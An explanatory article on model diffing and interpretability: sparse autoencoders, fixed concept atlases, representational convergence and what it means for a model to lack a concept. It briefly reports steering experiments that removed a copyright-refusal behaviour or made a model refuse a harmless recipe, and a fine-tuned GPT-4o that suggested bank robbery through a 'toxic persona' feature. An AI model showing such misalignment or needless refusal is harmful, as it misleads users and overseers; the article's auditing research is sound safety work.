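# Detecting concepts that a new AI model has and a reference model lacks

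## Models, activations and dictionaries of features

Model diffing compares two AI models to find differences in their internal representations or behaviour. Typically, one is a recent model that researchers know little about (the *new model*), and the other is older or better understood (the *reference model*). One aim is to detect concepts that the new model has and the reference model lacks, since these could pose unfamiliar risks. Model diffing is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal computation.

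Developers need to look for new concepts inside a model because the evaluations they run on every new model can miss risks. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write those evaluations, so they cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of and learned to measure. Chris Olah's *Interpretability*, a prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals, separates known safety problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe, from unknown ones, "the things we didn't think to test for". Testing and human feedback have a reasonable chance against the known problems. Software engineers guard against unknown problems partly by reading the code, but a trained network has no readable code, only a very large number of parameters that no programmer wrote.

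Examining the whole model from scratch is too much work. Anthropic compares it to being given a million lines of code and told to find the security flaws. Programmers who update a program avoid this by using a diff tool, which shows only the lines that changed, perhaps 50 of the million. To build a similar tool for neural networks, researchers first need a unit equivalent to a line of code.

### Activations and directions

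A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text or one image. If the list has $d$ numbers, the activation can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

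Each position in the list is called a *neuron*. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so nobody could audit a model neuron by neuron. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers want to find *concepts*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". People need not have a word for it, which matters here because humans may never have named some of the concepts that only the new model has.

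Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction of one concept and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept on the input in question. A sentence about a chess tournament in Paris would have large weights on a chess direction and a Paris direction, and weights near zero on almost everything else. The projection of $h$ onto the chess direction then gives an estimate of how much chess there is in the activation, and adding more of that direction should push the output towards chess.

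Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. A method that looks only for directions may split such a concept into pieces or miss it.

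### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could represent at most 4,000 concepts, which seems far too few for a model that handles dozens of languages and most of the sciences. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between concepts.

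*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in a space of two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others, so the projection of any arrow onto another is $-1/2$. When only red is present, the activation's projection is 1 onto red and $-1/2$ onto green and blue, and a rule that sets negative projections to zero recovers the right answer. When red and green are both present at full strength, the projections onto them are both $1/2$, so the two colours are still recoverable but too weak. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so the information is lost. In the small trained networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features settled into triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons.

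Superposition helps only if few concepts are active at the same time, because without high sparsity, interference cancels the benefit (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. Most concepts are rare enough for superposition to work, since few sentences are about chess and hardly any are about chess, Korean grammar and HTTP requests together.

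It is still unclear how far superposition describes large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it very unclear what to generalise from its small networks to real ones. Mixed neurons, which respond to several features, do not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for A and B, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though superposition plays no part. There is still a practical reason to search for directions, because the methods below can recover interpretable features whether or not superposition is why neurons are mixed.

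### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to learn that set from many example activations. This is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. For language models, researchers usually train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network, on the activations of the model under study. The SAE learns a *dictionary*, which is a set of *features*. Each feature is a learned unit with a direction in activation space and a strength on each input, and the concept is whatever the feature stands for.

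An SAE works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $z$, by a matrix multiplication that ends with setting negative values to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

A decoder then rebuilds the activation. It multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction, the *decoder vector* $d_i$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

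There are many more features than dimensions. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely split 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

The standard loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The squared term measures the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Minimizing this error forces the features to preserve information but does not make them interpretable, because an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy every activation perfectly through meaningless features. The sum of strengths, the *L1 penalty*, discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and the number $\lambda$ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and using few features. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder vectors or include it in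 the penalty. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$ by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector.

Researchers would like to penalise the number of active features, but that count changes in whole-number steps, which gives training no slope to follow. They use the L1 penalty instead, which makes features too weak, an effect called shrinkage. For a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1, true strength $a$ and activation $z$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The feature is therefore too weak by $\lambda/2$, and if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$ it does not activate at all. Shrinkage leaves some reconstruction error even on inputs whose concept the dictionary contains, which makes it harder to use the error as a sign of missing concepts.

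*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a *top-k* rule, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training then minimises the squared error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, and no penalty pulls the remaining strengths towards zero. At equal sparsity, top-k dictionaries rebuilt activations more accurately than the L1 baseline, and the gap widened with dictionary size. A fixed $k$ is somewhat crude, since a dense legal clause presumably involves more concepts than a comma. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

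Researchers have applied both kinds to production models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained L1 dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which only 7% of the features were dead. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions worsened to the level of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

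Even a very large dictionary is therefore incomplete, so a concept's absence from it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A dictionary's features also depend partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and that rare features vary most. Training one dictionary per model and comparing the two lists will show differences that have nothing to do with the models.

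### Labels and steering

The directions an SAE finds come without labels. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, a language model has to do most of the labeling. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the inputs with the strongest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while those with weaker activations also included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

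Templeton and colleagues require that a label's concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. To check the first requirement, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activating examples per feature against a rubric. For the few features they chose to check, all the strong activations fitted the label.

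A label can pass a test of this sort and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored high under an earlier automatic method because it covers every case where the feature activates, and the method gave little weight to the many cases where the word appears and the feature does not activate. They found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. In a search for new concepts, a broad, familiar label makes a narrow, novel feature look like something the reference model already has.

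A feature can also fail to fire when its concept is present. In one such failure, called absorption, a general feature such as "starts with S" doesn't fire on the token "short" because a narrower feature for that word already includes part of the general feature's direction.

To check whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers use *steering*. While the model runs, they add a multiple of the feature's direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic did this with a "copyright refusal" feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to produce the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though the text soon became incoherent. With the feature amplified, it refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. In Qwen3-8B, a model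 from the Chinese company Alibaba, suppressing a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements.

Amplifying and suppressing a feature do not always have opposite effects. Amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature's direction can evidently produce the behaviour, but it is much less clear whether the model relies on it in normal use. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended mechanism, so they treat successful steering only as evidence of causal influence.

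### Reviewing only the difference

Labelled features could make it possible to diff two models by setting aside what they share and reviewing the rest. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem, to the best of their knowledge, to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Olah led that team, and a November 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes its goal as a systematic comparison of models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions". In a 2021 prompt, Olah compared the approach to code review and hoped that auditors would "only need to analyze that diff for safety problems". Models may differ in which features they have, but they may also use shared features differently, and a list of features exclusive to one model would miss those differences.

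The most common pair is a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues note that developers use it extensively for commercially deployed models, and that many theoretical arguments about safety risk suggest fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous, especially after reinforcement learning. The comparison is also relatively easy because both models have the same dimensions and SAEs from a base model largely keep working on its fine-tuned variants, which suggests that fine-tuning makes only a small set of changes.

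Researchers also compare two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved from a single training run. The 2019 post suggested this as a way to track how a model changes during training. Feature directions drift over a run, so a feature in one checkpoint doesn't automatically correspond to one in the next. Comparing successive public versions of a product is a similar task. Anthropic suggests that a diff might have flagged the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, although nobody ran that test.

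Unrelated models are the hardest to compare. Their activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the 700th number in one model does not correspond to the 700th in the other. The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same computation. Researchers therefore have to learn a correspondence from both models' activations on the same text, for example with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. Anthropic has compared unrelated models this way. A single comparison can turn up thousands of features that appear in only one model, but Anthropic says that perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to a meaningful risk.

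## What a fixed concept atlas can and cannot report

Labelling a new dictionary for every model is expensive, so several groups have tried to reuse the labels from a model they already understand. A *concept atlas* is a dictionary whose features already have descriptions, and it stays fixed while researchers compare other models with it. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find and steer familiar concepts in models that nobody has interpreted. The method does this fairly well, but it cannot reveal a concept that the atlas lacks, and none of the paper's tests would have exposed this limitation.

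### How Atlas-Alignment translates a model

The atlas comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Puri and colleagues used two of the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for this model under the name Gemma Scope. Both are from layer 20, and they have about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Automated labelling produced the feature descriptions. The new models were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

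The first step is to run the same texts through both models. Puri and colleagues took a million passages of about 30 tokens each from the Pile, a public text collection from 2020, and used half to fit the translation and half to test it. Different models split text into different tokens, so their activations do not line up token by token. The method therefore records only the highest value that each neuron or feature reaches in a passage, which is called max-pooling. This gives two tables with one row per passage. Table $A_s$ has a column for each neuron in one layer of the new model, and table $A_c$ has a column for each atlas feature.

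The second step is to find a matrix $T$ that relates the two tables. Each row of $T$ describes one neuron of the new model as a weighted mix of atlas features. Of the five ways of fitting $T$ that the team tried, the best was *orthogonal Procrustes*:

$$\min_T \; \lVert A_s - A_c T^\top \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad T T^\top = I.$$

The constraint forces every row of $T$ to have length 1 and every pair of rows to be perpendicular. The map can therefore rotate or reflect the new model's space but cannot stretch or shrink any part of it. Before fitting, the method scales each passage's activations to length 1, so only their direction matters.

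Third, the researcher writes a *concept query* $q$, which is a list of weights over the atlas features. To look for chess, one can put a 1 on the feature labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures" and a 0 everywhere else. Alternatively, one can run texts about a topic through Gemma and average the atlas activations. The score of neuron $k$ is the cosine similarity between the query and the neuron's row $t_k$:

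$$s_k = \frac{t_k \cdot q}{\lVert t_k \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}.$$

The highest-scoring neurons are the candidates. For the chess query, the highest-scoring neuron is in layer 3 of the base Llama model and responds to annotated chess games. A query built from several features about secrets and deception led to two relevant neurons in layer 12. Such queries are useful to an auditor who already knows what to look for.

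The list of scores also works as a steering vector. The method adds it to the activations, then scales them back to their original length. Steering with a query for dogs and cats changed Llama's joke about a scarecrow into one about a cat joining a band.

### What the tests measured

To check the translation, Puri and colleagues picked 100 atlas features at random. For each feature, they ranked the held-out passages by how strongly they activated it in Gemma, then ranked them again by how closely the new model's activations matched the translated query. Average precision measures whether the passages that activate the feature come near the top of the second ranking. Procrustes scored between 0.36 and 0.49, depending on the model and layer, while a random ranking would score 0.046. Ordinary linear regression, which drops the constraint on $T$, scored between 0.13 and 0.23. The translation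 clearly preserves a lot of meaning but makes many mistakes. All 100 concepts came from the atlas, so the test could not have detected a foreign one.

The retrieval test looks more promising at first, because it starts from neurons in the new model. The team took existing automatic descriptions of neurons in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had GPT-4o mini write 20 texts to fit each description. They ran these texts through the atlas, averaged the activations into a query, and checked where the original neuron ranked. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the neuron's rank) was 0.97. The score would be this high if, for example, the right neuron ranked first 94% of the time and second otherwise.

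That figure covers 454 neurons, about 3% of the 14,336 in the layer. Puri and colleagues kept a neuron only if its description was reliable and the generated texts activated it more than any other. The ranking also evidently included only these 454 neurons, since the chance level they give, 0.015, matches a random ranking of 454 candidates. For the whole layer it would be about 0.0007. These filters are reasonable for comparing translation methods but unusable for detecting new concepts, because they remove the neurons whose concepts nobody could describe.

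A neuron can also pass this test when the atlas has no feature for its concept. For example, a neuron might respond to a board game invented last year. Texts about the game would activate atlas features for rules, boards and winning. If no other neuron in the test has exactly that combination of features, the neuron ranks first, even though none of the labels mentions the game.

For steering, the team built ten queries on topics such as gardening and video games, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the continuations expressed the concept. The score is the share of continuations that gained the concept, out of those that lacked it without steering. Procrustes reached 24% to 55% when steering a single layer and 85% with five layers of Llama at once. Random directions stayed below 8%. In a separate comparison, steering vectors built inside Llama from labelled examples outperformed translated ones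 by only 5.6 percentage points on average. These results are strong evidence that the translation affects behaviour, but every query again began with concepts on the list.

### Why the answer is never "none of these"

Suppose one neuron in the new model stands for a concept that the atlas lacks. The constraint $TT^\top = I$ still gives its row of $T$ a length of 1, so the neuron gets a description in familiar concepts with the same total length as a chess neuron's. Dropping the constraint alone would not fix this, because the cosine score also divides each row by its length.

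When the two spaces have the same number of dimensions, one solves the Procrustes problem by computing the singular value decomposition $A_s^\top A_c = U \Sigma V^\top$ and setting $T = UV^\top$. The decomposition pairs directions in the new model with directions in the atlas, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly each pair is active together. A value near zero is a warning sign, because it means the texts provide almost no evidence that the pair matches. But $T$ leaves out $\Sigma$, so such a pair counts as much as the best one.

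An auditor using a fixed atlas can miss a concept that makes up most of an activation. For example, suppose the axes of the activation $(3, 4, 12)$ are chess, Paris, and a concept that the atlas does not cover. The atlas picks up only $(3, 4)$, which becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ after scaling to length 1. The activation $(3, 4, 0)$, which contains none of the third concept, gives the same result. Yet the squared length of the first activation is $9 + 16 + 144 = 169$, and the third concept accounts for 144/169, or 85%, of that squared length.

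In this example the atlas has fewer features than the new model has neurons. Atlas-Alignment needs the reverse, since otherwise the rows of $T$ could not all be perpendicular. Its map then preserves the activation's full length, so the component of 12 must appear among the labelled concepts. If the map sends the third axis to a feature for contract law, the scaled description is roughly $(0.23, 0.31, 0.92)$, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the text is mostly about contracts, which is arguably worse than leaving the concept out.

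An auditor may not be able to tell from a row's weights that a description fits badly. A row spread evenly over 16,384 features would have a weight of only 1/128 on each, which might look suspicious, but a neuron that responds to several familiar concepts also has a spread-out row. And if an unfamiliar concept usually appears alongside a familiar one, its row may be sharply focused on the wrong label. Puri and colleagues set no threshold below which a match counts as a failure.

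In real models too, a near-perfect retrieval score can hide the fact that much of a model's activation variance is unmapped. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected several language models to one shared space. When they added OLMo-2-7B, they could match its representation of a text to another model's representation of the same text at least 99.6% of the time. Yet mapping OLMo's normalised activations into the shared space and back preserved only 73% of their variance. They suspect the rest was lost because OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has only 3,072.

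The atlas may also lack concepts that its own model has, because the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts shared only 30% of their features.

### Why researchers want atlases anyway

The main argument for atlases is efficiency. According to Puri and colleagues, training and labelling an SAE usually means running billions of tokens through the model for every layer of interest. Atlas-Alignment used about 30 million, and they estimate that it makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times more efficient. Its retrieval score was already 0.94 with a tenth of the fitting data. Kim and colleagues needed only about 10,000 matched text positions to connect OLMo to their shared space.

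Sharing one dictionary across models need not reduce accuracy much. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each. It explained 80.3% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately. They could then freeze the dictionary and attach more models while keeping the existing descriptions.

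These results are partly due to the choice of models that suit the approach. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested how well a simple linear map could match each candidate model's activations to those of a Llama model. Every candidate matched either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and the team excluded the low-matching group. However, a new model that matches poorly may be the one an auditor most needs to understand.

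Puri and colleagues make a more ambitious argument that a single atlas could eventually serve every model. They appeal to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. If all models end up with the same concepts, an atlas built from one would work for the others.

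The hypothesis would remove the problem of foreign concepts only if the two models shared all their concepts, including rare ones, and the atlas contained all of them. High average similarity is not enough. The original study used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. A concept that appears in one input out of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size, so two models could differ completely on that concept without any effect on the score.

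The hypothesis also describes a trend as models improve. An atlas usually comes from an older or smaller model, and Gemma 2 2B is presumably far from where the strongest models are heading. Even if models converge in the long run, there could still be a large gap between today's frontier models and Gemma.

### Do models converge?

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing neighbours. For each image and its caption, researchers find the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and count how many image-caption pairs appear in both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grows as language models get better.

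Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much similarity arises by chance. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then recomputed the scores. On measures that compare the whole space at once, wider models scored higher even with shuffled pairs. Deeper models did too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. After correction for these effects, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared in the whole-space measures. It remained in neighbour overlap, but the distances between neighbours did not converge.

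Later papers disagree about how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly agree about which items are related, both locally and across the whole space, but agree much less about distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that applying the correction to the best match among many layers can remove a real trend. The trend kept its sign when the paper compared fixed layers. The paper considers convergence of the whole space an open question.

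The dispute over distances matters for Atlas-Alignment because a Procrustes map preserves distances. It can fit well only to the extent that distances in the two models match, and they may not match even when items have the same neighbours in both.

Most of this work compares images with text, which is harder than comparing two language models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. Overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and they conclude that the two share broad categories but not fine detail. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger pool are much closer. Overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable as the pool grew, which is encouraging for an atlas that only has to cover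 language models.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports more pessimistic results for language models. It compared 16 models, including Gemma 2 2B, on 800 reasoning problems, and split each model at the layer where a simple classifier first does better than chance at predicting whether the answer will be correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Even high scores may not mean much, since models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 against one another, while trained models scored 0.612. Still, Atlas-Alignment worked about as well in layer 30 of Llama as in layer 3. Evidently, models can differ greatly in their later layers while many familiar concepts remain translatable.

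The sparse features in an atlas may be better suited to comparison than raw activations. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that SAE features usually showed more neighbour overlap across models than the activations they came from, but they tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters. They also found that agreement between language models and text-embedding models falls as words become rarer, which they attribute to noise from scarce training data. A concept that only the newest model has is likely to be rare in ordinary text, so agreement is probably weakest for the concepts that matter most to an auditor.

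*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what an atlas leaves out. Wu and Che took five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, trained an atlas on four of them, and fitted a linear map from its features to the activations of the fifth. When Mistral was left out, 59% of the variance in its activations remained unexplained, compared with 35% when it was included in training. For Qwen the figures were 73% and 53%. Concepts the atlas lacks don't account for all of the unexplained variance, since even the models used in training had 31% to 53% unexplained, and Qwen has a few very large activation values that are hard to reconstruct. But leaving a model out added at least 20 percentage points, even though all five models are similar in size. Wu and Che therefore train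 a second dictionary on the part of the activations that the atlas fails to reconstruct.

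## What it means for the reference model to lack a concept

When a concept atlas leaves part of a new model's activations unexplained, one possible reason is that the reference model lacks a concept. But "lacks" can mean several things, and evidence that the model lacks a concept in one sense may be only weak evidence that it lacks the concept in another.

Take zugzwang, a situation in chess where a player has to move but would be better off not moving. Suppose the new model has a feature that activates on such positions. Someone who reports that the reference model lacks the concept might be making any of these five claims:

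| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The atlas has no label for zugzwang. | A search of the descriptions finds nothing. | A feature for zugzwang may exist under another label. |
| The reference's dictionary has no feature for zugzwang. | No feature activates reliably on examples, even in dictionaries of other sizes. | The model may represent zugzwang anyway. |
| The reference's activations have no matching direction. | No linear function of the activations tracks zugzwang. | The model may represent it nonlinearly or at another layer. |
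| The reference has the concept, but it is weaker, rotated or active in other contexts. | A direction in each model responds to zugzwang, but its strength, angle or typical inputs differ. | The difference may or may not affect what the model can do. |
| The reference cannot win endgames that depend on zugzwang. | It fails over many attempts, even with hints. | It may have every concept it needs. |

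If a model has no direction for zugzwang, an accurate dictionary of its activations will have no feature for it, and an accurate atlas will have no label for it. But a missing feature or label doesn't prove that the model lacks the direction, since either can be missing for reasons unrelated to the model. Having the concept is also different from playing well. A model might recognise zugzwang and still lose, or win by searching through moves without using the concept.

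### Missing labels and missing features

A missing label is the easiest kind of absence to establish and the least informative. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that automatic labelling described only as "OpenAI". Amplifying the feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. An auditor searching the labels for features that control a model's identity could easily have missed it. It is safer to run examples of the concept through the dictionary and see which features activate, whatever their labels.

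If no feature in the reference model's dictionary matches a concept, the dictionary may have missed a concept that the model has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer of GPT-2. The dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest features in the 768-feature dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. In total, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. Since both dictionaries describe the same model, the features missing from the smaller one cannot be concepts that the model lacks.

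Larger dictionaries also have gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the category that affects the model's behaviour. An auditor should therefore check several dictionaries before concluding that a feature is missing. Very small dictionaries are more consistent, but they can only cover broad categories. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) retrained a 15-feature dictionary of reasoning steps from different random starts in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, and 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found.

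A dictionary can also contain a concept without having a single feature for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, which they had found without a dictionary, and compared each with all 131,072 features of a crosscoder. The highest cosine similarities were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. Values this low are possible even when the crosscoder contains the concept, because a direction made of equal parts of seven perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$ with each of them. When they rebuilt the sycophancy direction for Qwen3-8B out of the shared features closest to it, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Together, several of the crosscoder's features evidently captured enough of the concept to produce this behavior.

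### Missing directions

Researchers have to examine the reference's activations without its dictionary to show that it has no matching direction. They can train a linear function on those activations to predict how strongly the new model's feature activates on the same text. They can also use a linear map to translate the feature's direction into the reference's activation space, then check whether steering the reference with it has the same effect as steering the new model with the original. If both attempts fail, the reference probably has no matching direction at that layer.

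A reference model may still have a concept even if it lacks the new model's feature for it. Qwen has a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Llama lacks, but Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that this does not mean Llama is "unaware of the concept". They claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour. Llama can presumably describe the party's position on Taiwan, but it seems to lack a single direction that makes it argue for that position.

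A model can represent a concept without giving it a direction. Suppose the reference has two independent features whose strengths, $a$ and $b$, are each $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time. The concept $c$ is present ($+1$) when the two agree and absent ($-1$) when they differ, so $c = ab$. Since $a^2 = 1$, the product $a \cdot c$ equals $b$, which averages zero. Similarly, $b \cdot c$ equals $a$, which also averages zero. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ is therefore correlated with the concept, yet the two together determine it, and a later layer could compute it. Barez and colleagues accordingly list it as a misuse of simple classifiers to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

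Allowing any function of the activations would create the opposite problem. Early layers retain most of the information in the text, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could learn by itself to recognise zugzwang from the position of the pieces. No concept that depends on the text would then count as missing. Researchers must therefore decide how simple the readout has to be. Linear functions are a reasonable choice because each part of a transformer begins by applying a matrix to the activations, so it can immediately use a concept that has its own direction. A concept that is missing by this standard may still be computable from the activations, but it is not readily available.

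### Concepts that have rotated or grown stronger

A feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an existing feature that the model represents differently afterwards. They advise treating every claim that a feature is exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

A concept whose direction has changed can be hard to distinguish from a new concept. Suppose a concept has the direction $(1, 0)$ in the reference model and $(0.6, 0.8)$ after fine-tuning. At strength 10, it now produces the activation $(6, 8)$. A dictionary of the reference model's concepts would represent this as the old concept at strength 6 and leave $(0, 8)$ unexplained. But the fine-tuned model would produce the same activation if the old concept had kept its direction and was present at strength 6, and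 a new concept with the direction $(0, 1)$ was present at strength 8. If the old and new concepts always occurred together in these proportions, we couldn't tell from the activations alone whether the old concept had changed direction or a new one had appeared.

An auditor could look for texts that contain one of the supposed concepts without the other, or follow the direction through the checkpoints between the two models. SAE-Track, one of the methods in the survey by Barez and colleagues, trains each checkpoint's dictionary starting from the previous checkpoint's, so that features stay matched as they drift. Two unrelated models have no checkpoints between them, so an auditor can't follow a direction from one to the other this way.

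A concept can also keep its direction and become more active, which may be enough to make a model dangerous. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow areas. One version, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. To find the cause, they trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, and steered with the 1,000 most promising. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest influence. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

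Wang and colleagues trained the dictionary without the fine-tuned models, so they could not have found an entirely new concept this way. Fine-tuning may also have created new features. But the original model already had a direction that was sufficient to produce the behaviour, so a list of features exclusive to the fine-tuned model would have left out the most important one.

### Compounds of old concepts

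A feature with no close match in the reference model may still be a combination of concepts that the reference model has. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same blue square with one.

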